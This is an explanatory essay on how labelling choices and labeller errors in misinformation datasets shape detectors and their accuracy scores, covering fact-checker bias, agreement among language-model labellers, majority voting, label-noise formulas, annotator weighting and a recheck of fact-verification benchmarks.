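Community Notes also depends on the other labellers. Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma (2024), in *Who Checks the Checkers?*, studied the sources that notes cited from 2021 to January 2024. Nearly half of the links to the 500 most popular sources led to news outlets. Among fact-checking sites, contributors cited Snopes, PolitiFact and FactCheck.org most often. A note that agrees with PolitiFact may therefore be repeating PolitiFact's research. The crowd's agreement still shows that people with different politics accepted the evidence.

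### Do the labels reflect fact-checkers' politics?

Critics argue that fact-checkers, journalists and academics tend to be liberal, and that their labels therefore treat conservative claims and outlets unfairly. A detector trained on those labels would learn the same bias. In one survey that Allen and colleagues cite, 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans thought fact-checkers were biased. This distrust is a practical problem for platforms, but it is weak evidence that the labels are wrong.

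In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the related argument that platforms must be biased because they punish conservatives more often. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend the pro-Trump users as the pro-Biden users, but the pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites.

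This reply would have been circular if the site ratings had come only from liberal fact-checkers, so Mosleh and colleagues repeated the analysis with ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople, and then with ratings from Republicans alone. The difference remained both times. They found similar patterns in other data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023.

Republican raters also found the difference in what people shared, so liberal raters did not create the whole difference. Unequal punishment isn't enough to prove bias, because a group that breaks a neutral rule more often will be punished more often. MIT Sloan (2024) wrote in a release that the imbalance "is not evidence of biased policies".

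It isn't evidence of neutral policies either, because a platform could treat one side unfairly even if that side did share more misinformation. To test for this, researchers would need to compare how the platform treated people from each side who posted equally misleading content.

The laypeople also rated outlets, not the articles people shared, so their labels have the usual weaknesses of publisher ratings. Allen and colleagues point out that laypeople overwhelmingly distrust outlets they haven't heard of. If conservatives shared more links to obscure sites, some of the difference could reflect unfamiliarity rather than poor quality. A large difference between groups of outlets is also weak evidence about borderline claims, where a fact-checker's politics could most influence the label.

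Renault and colleagues avoid the problem of publisher ratings by using Community Notes, which are about particular posts. Of the posts whose notes reached "helpful" status, 13,658 came from Republicans and 5,911 from Democrats, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. A random sample of posts contained more from Democrats, so the difference is not explained by Republicans posting more.

If the imbalance arose because Democrats were more active in writing and rating notes, the requirement for agreement across viewpoints should have reduced it. Instead, the Republican share rose from 60% of the posts with proposed notes to 70% of those with successful ones. Contributors still chose which posts to examine, and according to Kangur and colleagues, most of the news outlets contributors cited leaned left and had high ratings for factual accuracy. The ratio is therefore not an estimate of how much misinformation each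 side posts, but it is hard to explain by fact-checkers' bias alone.

The accusation of bias has nonetheless changed what platforms do. Renault and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that X and Meta had both abandoned professional fact-checking in favour of notes from users. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had done so only in the United States, where it ended its fact-checking programme in April 2025, and at that time it still paid fact-checkers in other countries. Dataset builders who rely on verdicts that Meta paid for therefore have fewer new US labels.

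### When language models agree

Language models can label far more posts than people can. Since one model's label may be wrong, some researchers use two or more models and treat agreement between them as a sign that the label is right. Pessianzadeh, Jamie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, did this with 133,813 Reddit posts about cancer. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 posts as misinformation and Gemini 3.0 Flash flagged 3,680. The team kept the 1,730 posts that both models flagged and left out the 3,153 that only one flagged.

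The two models gave 97.6% of the posts the same label, mainly because both labeled nearly everything harmless. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.51. The team left out the posts on which the models disagreed, which removed many doubtful labels but also the hardest cases.

An earlier step in the study shows that models can agree on a label that experts do not share. To choose posts for cancer specialists to label, the team took 200 that several other models agreed were misinformation and 200 that they agreed were not. The specialists found misinformation in 161 of the 400, so at least 39 of the 200 posts the models had flagged, or about one in five, did not match the specialists' label. Pessianzadeh and colleagues warn that agreement between models is not clinical ground truth and may reproduce blind spots that the models share.

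Zhou and Lin (2026) measured those shared blind spots directly in *JuryProbe*. They took true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and made them false by changing a number or a name. Three small language models then had to accept or reject each claim without looking anything up. To set aside claims that were too hard, the researchers focused on those that a stronger model, GPT-4o, had correctly rejected.

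The three models unanimously accepted 15.9% of the claims with a false number. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been only about 5%. They unanimously accepted 3.1% of the claims with a false name, which is 18 times the rate expected from independent errors.

The results also show that agreement among the three models can provide strong evidence about one kind of claim and almost none about another. In tests on all the altered numbers, the models unanimously accepted 27% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones, so unanimous acceptance was only about 1.4 times as likely for a true claim as for a false one. By Goldman's method, if a claim seemed equally likely to be true or false beforehand, unanimous acceptance would raise the probability that it was true to just 58%. For altered names, the ratio was about 11, which would raise the probability to 92%.

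Rejections were unreliable too. By majority vote, the panel accepted only 58% to 64% of the true claims, so a dataset built from its votes would label more than a third of true claims false.

These models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, which would probably catch many of the altered claims. But on 190 false scientific claims, a panel of larger models, two of them with at least 70 billion parameters, made more unanimous errors than the small models did (21 versus 10). Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can easily pick up the same misconceptions.

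The models did much better with evidence. When Zhou and Lin supplied a trusted reference with each claim, the small panel made no unanimous errors on the altered numbers, the altered names or the scientific claims. When they instead supplied passages from a deliberately weak search tool, the panel made at most two unanimous errors on the scientific claims, but it also rejected more of the true ones. Someone has to find each reference and decide whether to trust it, which brings back much of the work that model labels were supposed to save.

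References did not help with every kind of error. Zhou and Lin also tested 300 false claims that contradicted themselves. A majority of the models accepted four of these claims without references but 42 with them. The models may have been comparing each claim with the reference and overlooked the contradiction within the claim.

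## How does disagreement among labellers reach a model's output?

PolitiFact rated Donald Trump's boast about environmental awards "half true", because he had received one, while the Washington Post gave it four Pinocchios. Most detectors learn from a single label per claim, so their builders have to turn a disagreement like this into one answer. They may convert the verdicts to a common scale, take a vote among labellers, or both. The model learns from the result, including any mistakes in it.

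### Converting verdicts to a common scale

Fact-checking organisations rate claims on different scales. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) describes a dataset whose sources each used between 2 and 27 possible ratings. The dataset's builders kept the original ratings because converting them to one scale was so hard, but most teams try to convert them.

The dataset for CLARITI, the project that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues followed, is a well-documented example. In *MuMiN*, Nielsen and McConville (2022) describe collecting 128,070 checked claims from 115 organisations, whose verdicts came as free text in many languages. They read 2,500 different verdicts and sorted them into "factual", "misinformation" and "other". They classified "mostly true" as factual but "half true" as misinformation, on the grounds that a statement with a significant false part is misleading. They put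 inconclusive verdicts into "other" and dropped those claims.

They then trained a language model to sort the remaining verdicts by the same rules. It achieved a macro F1 of 0.99 for the two main categories on 1,000 verdicts the team had sorted by hand. This score shows that the model applied the rules consistently, but it is no evidence that "half true" belongs with misinformation.

Under these rules, both verdicts on the award claim become "misinformation", so the disagreement disappears. The project tried to avoid ambiguous labels by keeping only claims on which the fact-checkers' verdicts were unanimous. But if the team compared the verdicts after converting them, the award claim would have counted as unanimous. The filter also can't detect a disagreement unless two organisations have checked the same claim, which is rare.

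Whether the rule for "half true" is reasonable depends on the definition of misinformation. PolitiFact gives this rating to statements that are partly accurate but omit important details or take things out of context, according to *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025). Such statements fit the definition Nielsen and McConville favour, "false or misleading", but not one that requires falsity. A platform that used the detector to remove false claims would therefore be relying on labels based on a different definition.

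Other teams have chosen different rules:

- Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, put "half-true" in a middle category called "Partly False/Misleading". They describe the standardisation of labels as inherently subjective when fact-checkers write long explanations instead of giving a single verdict.
- *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) counts "mixture" as false. It also counts "unproven" as false, although an unproven claim may turn out to be true.
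- *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) leaves 6,646 claims out of its true-or-false set because their verdicts fit neither category.

The award claim could therefore be labelled misinformation in one dataset, labelled partly false in another and left out of a third, even if no fact-checker changed a verdict.

Conversion can also introduce mistakes. Altuncu and colleagues sorted 68 common verdicts by hand and trained a model to convert the rest into six categories. They reviewed the 1,564 conversions in which the model's confidence was below 50%, but any mistakes at or above that threshold would have remained in the dataset.

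The choice of rule matters greatly when one category is small. CLARITI's final dataset has 12,914 claims, of which 94.79% are labelled misinformation and about 670 are labelled factual. Nielsen and McConville think the imbalance arose because fact-checkers prefer novel claims, which tend to be false. If 500 of the claims labelled misinformation had originally been rated "half true" (an invented figure), counting them as factual instead would have enlarged the factual category by about three-quarters and substantially changed the examples from which a model learns to recognise factual claims.

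The team then used software to find Twitter threads whose content resembled each claim, and gave each thread the claim's CLARITI label. Nielsen and McConville acknowledge that this automatic matching produced some wrong labels. One likely cause is that a tweet denying a rumour can resemble the rumour as closely as a tweet spreading it.

Developers have a practical reason to merge ratings, since models match broad categories more often than fine ones. In *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* (2024), the same prompt matched 67% of PolitiFact's verdicts when there were two categories and 29% when there were six. Some of that drop is inevitable, because random guesses would match 50% of verdicts with two equally common categories and 17% with six. The paper suggests that the six-way labels may also be too subjective.

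### How a majority vote hides a divided panel

Suppose a team asks a panel of labellers about the award claim instead of relying on published verdicts. Of all the people it could have asked, 60% would call the claim false and 40% would call it true. The team picks five at random and records the majority answer. The probability that at least three of the five say "false" is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

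The terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five people say "false". Larger panels make the outcome more certain:

| Size of panel | Chance of a "false" label if 60% would say "false" | Chance if 90% would say "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% |
| 5 | 68% | 99% |
| 25 | 85% | Over 99.9% |
| 101 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

Two separate panels of five would give the claim opposite labels 43% of the time, because the label depends heavily on who is asked. Two panels of 101 would do so only 4% of the time. The larger panel makes the label much more reliable, but public opinion on the claim is just as divided, and the dataset records the same label for it as for a claim that nearly everybody calls false.

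A model trained on the majority labels of many such claims will tend to give each one a 98% probability of being misinformation. Users could easily read this as near-certainty that the claim is false, but it is the probability that a majority of a panel of 101 would label it misinformation.

Majority voting is still a good method when there is a fact to discover and the labellers make independent mistakes, because those mistakes tend to cancel out. If the question is what the official vote count was, the 40% who answered differently were mistaken, and a dataset loses little by leaving out their answers.

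The award claim is harder because labellers may agree that Trump received one award but disagree about whether "awards" is a harmless exaggeration. A vote shows which view is more common, but not that the other is mistaken. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which models trained on majority labels inherited a bias against labellers with minority views. If the same 40% of labellers are outvoted on every such claim, the model will learn nothing from their answers.

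### How label errors change a model's decisions

To see how label errors affect training, suppose that each claim is either true or false. Without access to the truth, a model uses features such as a claim's wording, topic and source to estimate how often claims with those features are labelled "misinformation".

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula for how errors alter that estimate:

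observed probability = (1 − r1 − r0) × true probability + r0

The true probability is the share of claims with those features that are false, and the observed probability is the share labelled misinformation. r0 is the share of true claims that labellers mark as misinformation, and r1 is the share of false claims that they mark as factual. The formula calculates the observed probability by adding the share of claims that are false and labelled correctly to the share that are true and labelled wrongly. It assumes that r0 and r1 add up to less than 1. If they added up to exactly 1, the labels would carry no information about the truth, and if they added up to more, labellers would mark true claims as misinformation more often than false ones.

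For example, suppose a model cannot distinguish between 1,000 claims, of which 400 are false. Labellers mark all the false claims as misinformation (r1 = 0), but also 30% of the true ones (r0 = 0.3). They therefore label 580 claims as misinformation, 400 false and 180 true, so the observed probability of that label is 58%. If the model flags anything above 50%, it will flag all 1,000 claims, although most of them are true.

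A model that has learned the observed probabilities perfectly and uses a 50% cutoff will flag a claim when:

true probability > (0.5 − r0) / (1 − r1 − r0)

| True claims marked as misinformation (r0) | False claims marked as factual (r1) | The model flags claims whose chance of being false exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 29% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 71% |

When the two error rates are equal and below one half, the errors pull every estimate towards 50% but never across it. The model therefore makes the same decisions as with perfect labels, provided it has enough data and is flexible enough to learn the pattern. One-sided errors shift the model's boundary between misinformation and factual claims. A conversion rule that labels partly true claims as misinformation could easily produce such errors if many of those claims really belong in the factual category.

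Menon and colleagues show that even equal error rates can lead to wrong decisions when a platform uses a cutoff other than 50%. Suppose a platform removes a post only if the model gives it at least a 90% chance of being misinformation. If labellers make 20% errors in each direction, claims that are certainly false are labelled misinformation only 80% of the time. A model that had learned the labels perfectly would therefore never reach the cutoff, and the platform would remove nothing.

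Builders can correct for the error rates if they know them. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues show in *Learning with Noisy Labels* how to adjust training when the error rate depends only on whether the correct label is positive or negative. In the example above, subtracting 0.3 from the observed 0.58 and dividing by 0.7 recovers the true probability of 0.4. But to measure r0 for fact-checkers' verdicts, a team needs some claims whose truth it has established more reliably than the fact-checkers did.

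### Why systematic errors are worse than random ones

Labellers often make mistakes on the same kinds of content. They may know little about a topic, misread sarcasm in an unfamiliar dialect or distrust everything from a certain source. A model can use the topic, dialect or source to predict these mistakes, so it learns to treat those features as real signs of misinformation.

Suppose 10% of claims about vaccine side effects are false, and so are 10% of claims about sport (all figures here are invented). Labellers wrongly mark 60% of the true side-effect claims as misinformation, but only 5% of the true sport claims. If they also catch every false claim, they label 64% of side-effect claims and 14.5% of sport claims as misinformation. The model will flag every side-effect claim unless it finds other features that distinguish between those claims.

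More data of the same kind doesn't help. With a hundred claims about side effects, the model's estimate might be 55% or 73% by chance. With a million, it will be very close to 64%, which accurately reflects how labellers behave but is still a bad estimate of how often the claims are false. Random errors are much less harmful because no feature predicts them, and a larger dataset makes the real pattern easier to see.

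Menon and colleagues prove that labellers can make many more mistakes on hard topics than on easy ones without moving the 50% line, as long as true and false claims with the same features are equally likely to be mislabelled and the error rate stays below one half. The side-effect labels break both conditions, because only true claims are mislabelled, and more than half of them are.

Publisher-level labels are an extreme case. If every article from a low-rated site is labelled misinformation, r0 is 1 and r1 is 0 for that site, so the formula gives an observed probability of 100% no matter what share of its articles is false. The labels therefore contain no information about which of the site's articles are true.

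In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared how random and human labelling errors affect a model. They used the task of identifying the part of speech of each word in a tweet, for which experts had already supplied trusted labels. They replaced up to 20% of those labels with wrong ones, trained a language model on the result and tested it against the experts' labels. The model's performance stayed high when the wrong labels were random, but when they came from real labellers' mistakes, it fell steadily as the share of mistakes rose.

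In the hardest version of their experiment, Chong and colleagues trained a model on the majority answers of crowd workers, which differed from the experts' labels for 20.5% of the words. The model matched the experts on 82% of words, only slightly more than the crowd's 79.5%. By contrast, earlier research they cite found that neural networks could still perform well when random labels outnumbered the original ones by 100 to 1.

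The mechanism doesn't depend on the task or the model's size, although parts of speech are very different from political claims and the model was small by current standards. A more capable model may even learn labellers' habits better, since it can recognise subtler features of the text.

Builders who only prompt a language model avoid this training step, but labels can still affect the output because builders often try several prompts or cutoffs and keep the one that best matches the labels. For instance, *Combining Confidence Elicitation and Sample-based Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Misinformation Mitigation* compared three ways of prompting a model for a truth rating. The ratings matched between 40% and 67% of the binary labels, depending on the method. If labellers had systematically marked accurate side-effect claims as false, this kind of comparison would have favoured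 a prompt that lowered the model's truth ratings for those claims.

### Ambiguous claims, differing labellers and simple inconsistency

The label-noise formula treats every departure from the true label as an error and ignores its cause. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow methods from psychology and survey research to separate the causes. Their basic model has three parts:

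labelling error = difficulty of the item + the labeller's lasting tendencies + variation from one occasion to the next

They then add a fourth source of variation, for tasks where labellers can reasonably disagree about the right answer. The table gives an example of each source, using their claims where possible.

| Source of variation | Example | What a team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous item | "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" does not identify the study, so "false" and "unverifiable" are both defensible | Clarify the instructions and ask labellers for their reasons |
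| Lasting difference in skill or habit | A labeller without medical knowledge always rejects the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures | Recruit experts or train the labellers |
| One labeller's inconsistency | A tired labeller rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, having accepted it before | Shorten the sessions and vary the order of items |
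| Difference in interpretation | Two labellers know about Trump's single award but disagree about whether "awards" is misleading | Keep a record of both answers |

A single set of labels isn't enough to distinguish these causes. If one person labels an item "true" and another labels it "false", either of them may be careless, ignorant or applying a different standard. To find out which, a team needs several people to label the same items, and some of them to label the items again later.

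Chew and colleagues tested their framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four labellers had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's explanations without knowing who had written them. Errors, measured against a shared correct answer, depended more on the item than on the labeller, and the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. But the team called an item ambiguous if the labellers had accepted more than one answer, so this result partly restates their disagreement.

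But when the team counted an answer as an error only if the labeller later rejected their own explanation, almost all the variation was between labellers and very little was between items. A dataset can therefore seem to contain hard items or unusual labellers depending on what researchers count as a mistake.

Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in this dataset mainly reflects stable differences between people, and that a single correct answer is a poor description of the task. The evidence for this is mixed. Some labellers reviewed explanations much more strictly than others, but differences between items were nearly as large. The team treats the tendency of particular pairs of labellers to accept each other's reasoning as the hallmark of differing interpretations, but this tendency accounted for about a quarter as much variation as differences between items. With only four labellers,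 estimates of how much people differ are also very uncertain. The team warns that such patterns could come from shared shortcuts or unequal expertise.

The study also measured inconsistency only indirectly, by scoring the same original answer in two ways. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment and Sample Weighting for Knowledge-Based Misinformation Detection* (Cook, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2024) measured it directly in misinformation labelling. Six computer science students compared posts on X with false claims about the war in Ukraine and decided whether each post repeated the claim, debunked it or did neither. After a two-week break, each student relabelled 120 of their own items.

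Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 between different students and 0.70 between a student's first and second answers. Relative to chance, students contradicted themselves about 70% as often as they contradicted one another (0.30 / 0.42). This suggests that much of the disagreement between two people would have appeared even if one person had labelled the items twice. Someone who finds a post ambiguous may reasonably choose a different answer the second time, so the changed answers don't necessarily mean that the students were careless.

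Cook and colleagues give an example of such ambiguity from the pandemic. The known misinformation is that mosques stayed open during lockdown while churches had to close, and a post says only that churches had to close. A labeller who doesn't know which half of the original claim was false can't tell whether the post repeats the misinformation.

### Weighting labellers by reliability

Instead of giving every labeller an equal say, a team can give more weight to those who seem reliable. Cook and colleagues calculated each student's reliability as:

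reliability = λ × agreement with their own earlier answers + (1 − λ) × average agreement with other labellers

They tried each kind of agreement alone and an equal mix (λ = 0.5), and scaled the students' scores to average 1. During training, the model was penalised more for getting a reliable student's labels wrong. Where two students had labelled the same post, the more reliable one also had more influence on the combined label.

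Combining the equal mix with soft labels, which record the labellers' uncertainty, gave the best results. Compared with ordinary training, it raised macro F1 by 0.041 for one language model and 0.018 for another, though only the larger gain was statistically significant. With ordinary labels, weighting lowered the score in five of the six comparisons. The students' weights in the best version ranged only from 0.96 to 1.04, so weighting alone is unlikely to have caused a large improvement.

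The test also couldn't show whether the method helps with disputed posts, because it used only posts that both students had given the same label with reasonable confidence.

The main objection to reliability weighting is that a reasonable minority can look unreliable. Suppose one doctor and five people without medical training label claims about vitamin D. If the five share a misconception, the doctor will agree least with the others and so have the least influence on the model. The same would happen to a labeller who understood a dialect that the rest of the group misread. Weighting would then strengthen the systematic errors that a model learns most easily.

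Including self-agreement reduces this problem, because someone with a considered minority view will usually give the same answer twice. One of the six students agreed least with the others but most with their own earlier answers. This student's weight rose from 0.89, based only on agreement with others, to 1.04, the highest in the group, when self-agreement counted equally. The student who agreed most with the others was the least self-consistent and had the lowest combined weight.

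A labeller can be consistent and still be wrong. When claims can be checked against a record, a team can test labellers on claims it has verified independently and give more weight to those who do well, even if they are in the minority. That would protect the doctor's label in the vitamin D example. It wouldn't help with the dispute over "awards", where the labellers agree on the facts and no record can show whose standard is correct.

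## What does an accuracy score show when the labels may be wrong?

Label errors affect a detector's test results as well as its training. The detector's output counts as correct whenever it matches the label, even if both are wrong, and as an error whenever it contradicts a mistaken label. Its accuracy against the labels can therefore be higher or lower than its true accuracy, the share of claims it gets right. The gap depends on how many labels are wrong and on whether the detector makes the same mistakes as the labellers.

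### From accuracy against labels to true accuracy

Take a set of claims that are each either true or false. Let *A* be the detector's accuracy against labels, *q* the share of labels that are correct, and *a* the detector's true accuracy. With only two possible answers, the detector matches the label either when both are right or when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, so that the detector is no more likely to be wrong about a mislabelled claim than about any other, the probabilities multiply:

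A = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Rearranging gives the true accuracy:

a = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Suppose a detector scores 90% and 90% of the labels are correct. Then *a* is 0.8 / 0.8, or 1. The detector is perfect, and it scores below 100% only because a tenth of the labels are wrong.

How much an accuracy score shows about a detector's true accuracy depends on whether its errors are independent of the labellers' errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims in a test set are mislabelled, and the detector contradicts 100 labels, so it scores 90%. If those are the 100 wrong labels, the detector is right about every claim. If they are all correct labels, the detector is wrong about those 100 claims and also repeats the labellers' 100 mistakes, so it is right about only 800.

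Without any assumption about independence, all that follows is:

A − (1 − q) ≤ a ≤ 1 − |q − A|

True accuracy is lowest when the detector repeats every label error, and highest when as many as possible of the labels it contradicts are wrong. The table shows both formulas applied to a detector that scores 90%.

| Labels that are correct | True accuracy if errors are independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
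|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 94.4% | 85% | 95% |
| 90% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 85% | Cannot happen | 75% | 95% |
| 80% | Cannot happen | 70% | 90% |

The last two rows have no answer if the detector's errors are independent of the label errors, because even a perfect detector matches only the correct labels. If 85% of the labels in a test set of 1,000 claims are correct, a detector that scores 90% must have repeated at least 50 of the 150 label errors.

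Comparisons between detectors also depend on independence. If errors are independent and most labels are correct, the detector with the higher score is also more accurate. Research on noisy labels often makes a similar assumption, set out in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), that the chance of a label error depends only on an item's true category. Without independence, the detector with the lower score may be more accurate. If 90% of the labels are correct, a detector that scores 90% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 100%, and one that scores 85% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 75% to 95%.

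### Why detectors and labellers make the same mistakes

A trained classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent of the errors in its test labels, because the same people usually labelled both its training set and its test set. If it has learned their habitual mistakes, repeating them raises its accuracy score.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 claims are mislabelled, and the classifier repeats 80 of those errors and contradicts the other 20. It also contradicts 80 correct labels. It therefore disagrees with 100 labels in all and scores 90%. The independence formula would estimate its true accuracy at 100%, but it is right about only 840 claims, or 84%.

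An extra term makes the formula exact:

A = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) + 2c

Here *c* is the covariance between the detector being right and the label being right. It equals the share of claims on which both are right, minus *aq*. In the example, *c* = 0.82 − 0.756 = 0.064, which adds almost 13 points to the score. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a related result for symmetric label errors whose rate can vary from item to item.

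A prompted language model may never have seen the dataset's labels, but it can still share the labellers' mistakes if it has read their articles or if its searches lead to the same sources. Even a detector with no connection to the labellers will tend to struggle with the same hard claims. If the detector and the labellers are always right about the easier half of the claims, and each is right about 80% of the harder half, with errors independent within that half, then each is 90% accurate overall and they agree on 84% of claims. The independence formula would give the detector an accuracy of 92.5%, which is only slightly too high, whereas copied errors distort the result much more.

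Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calls the assumption that the two tests err independently "generally untenable" and calculates limits on the new test's performance without relying on it. The method also works when researchers know the older test's error rates only roughly. Similarly, if a team believes between 85% and 95% of its labels are correct, a detector's score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy from 75% to 100%.

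### Estimating how many labels are correct

These limits are useful only if a team has some idea of *q*. The most direct way to estimate it is to recheck a random sample of the labels more carefully than the original labellers did. If that is impossible, a team can try to estimate it from how often labellers agree.

Two labellers who make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of true-or-false claims. In reverse, if they agree on a share *g* of claims, and are equally accurate and better than chance, the accuracy of each is:

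accuracy = (1 + √(2g − 1)) / 2

If two labellers sort claims into true and false, are equally accurate, and make errors independently, then agreement on 82% of claims suggests that each is 90% accurate. But if both get another 5% of claims wrong because they rely on the same faulty statistic, the accuracy estimated from their agreement rises to 90.6%, while their real accuracy falls to 85.5%.

The labellers may also differ in ability. They would agree on 82% of claims if one were always right and the other were right 82% of the time. A third labeller makes it possible to calculate all three accuracies from the agreement rates of the three pairs, again assuming that the labellers' errors are independent. For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of claims, the labellers are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

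Dawid and Skene developed a fuller version in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm* (1979), with doctors' records of patients in mind. It also allows a labeller to make more mistakes on true claims than on false ones. It works by repetition:

1. Start with a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label.
2. Treat those answers as correct, and calculate each labeller's error rates.
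3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to labellers who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The method assumes that every item has one correct answer, that labellers err independently given that answer, and that each labeller is equally likely to err on every item in the same category. The labellers must also be mostly better than chance, or the method could produce the reverse of the right answers.

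Hui and Walter, in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (1980), showed that two tests are enough to estimate the error rates of both if researchers apply them to two groups of patients in which the disease is not equally common. The results in each group fall into four combinations, which give three independent proportions, so two groups give six. There are also six unknowns: two error rates for each test, and the share of each group that has the disease.

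A detector and a fact-checker could in principle serve as the two tests. The groups might be rumours that readers sent in, most of them false, and sentences from an encyclopedia, most of them true. But the method assumes that the error rates are the same in both groups, and rumours are probably harder to judge than encyclopedia sentences. It also assumes that the detector's errors are independent of the fact-checker's, which is in doubt if the detector learned from fact-checkers.

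A team with four or more classifiers can partly test whether the classifiers' errors are independent. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) estimates each classifier's accuracy from every group of three that includes it. In its experiments, these estimates were consistent when the errors were weakly correlated and conflicted when the correlation was strong.

A consistent result doesn't prove that the labels are right. Suppose four fact-checkers all copy figures from the same faulty database, and their only other errors are independent copying slips. The estimates from every group of three will be consistent, but they will measure how faithfully each person copied the database. Any method that relies on agreement alone can't distinguish the truth from an error that everyone shares.

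### Claims with no settled answer

The share of correct labels has a clear meaning only when each claim has a correct label. In the dispute over Donald Trump's "awards", labellers can agree on the facts and still label the claim differently. A detector's accuracy against the labels can still be measured, because its output either matches the recorded label or doesn't. But *q* and *a* are undefined for such a claim, so no formula can recover them.

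*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "signal" when it arises because the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions. Plank (2022) points out in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that conventional practice treats variation as noise and assumes that a ground truth exists.

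Dawid and Skene's method makes the same assumption. If 60% of labellers call the award claim misleading and 40% do not, it will still choose one answer and treat the other as a mistake. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents an alternative that can estimate a separate correct label for each group of labellers. In tests where the researchers knew each group's correct label, NUTMEG recovered both the majority's and the minority's answers, while the older methods recovered the majority's but missed more of the minority's as divisive items became more common. NUTMEG was less reliable at measuring how much of the disagreement was real, overestimating it when there was very little and underestimating it when there was a great deal.

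### Rechecking 14 benchmarks

How much these problems matter depends on how many labels are wrong or disputed. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for both in 14 public fact-verification benchmarks. Models tested on these benchmarks decide whether a document supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. The labels should therefore be more reliable than most misinformation labels, because the labeller can see all the evidence.

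The team first used a language model to remove statements that were too vague to verify, which eliminated about 42% of the examples. After some further filtering, they had a balanced set of 1,749. They then searched it for bad labels:

1. Four large language models judged every example. In about 40% of cases, at least one of them contradicted the label.
2. Language models acting as judges assessed the reasoning behind those answers for completeness, logic and faithfulness. The team kept the 344 examples where the reasoning passed on all three.
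3. Two of the researchers examined each of the 344, at about four minutes per example.

The researchers found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the whole set) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the label was right and the model was wrong. The ambiguity affected the researchers too. Their first-round answers agreed only 52.4% of the time, and they had to go back over 171 cases.

Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous examples changed the ranking of the models. The table shows the top five by macro F1.

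| Model | Original labels | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |

MiniCheck, a small model trained for this task, had seemed better than three much larger reasoning models but fell behind all three. These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones, but the closer two detectors' scores are, the fewer bad labels it takes to reverse their ranking.

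The new ranking isn't neutral either, because models helped choose which examples to recheck. Seo and colleagues examined an example only if a large language model had contradicted its label and given a convincing reason. Cleaning could therefore catch wrong labels that had counted against large models, but not those that had counted against only MiniCheck. The comparison leaves out the four models that chose the examples, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may well make similar judgements. The cleaned labels are probably more accurate than the originals, but some of the larger models' gains may come from how the examples were selected.

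Selection may also explain why o1's macro F1 was only 9.4 on the ambiguous examples, when guessing would have scored about 50. These examples were in the set because a strong model had disagreed with their labels, so other strong models were likely to disagree too. The team instead suggests that the benchmarks follow different conventions for ambiguous cases. Better evidence that the examples are hard to judge is that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same answer to 69.2% of them, compared with 85.3% of the cleaned examples.

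The 6.7% is also a minimum, because nobody rechecked a wrong label if all four models accepted it. NewsBench has the same limitation, since it used an automated judge to pick out its experts' doubtful labels. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their combined figure of 16% to the full benchmarks, because they had already filtered and rebalanced the data.

Even this minimum leaves a lot of uncertainty about a detector's true accuracy. Of the 1,590 examples that remain after excluding the ambiguous ones, at most 92.6% had correct original labels. If exactly 92.6% did, a detector with 90% accuracy against those labels could have a true accuracy anywhere between 82.6% and 97.4%.

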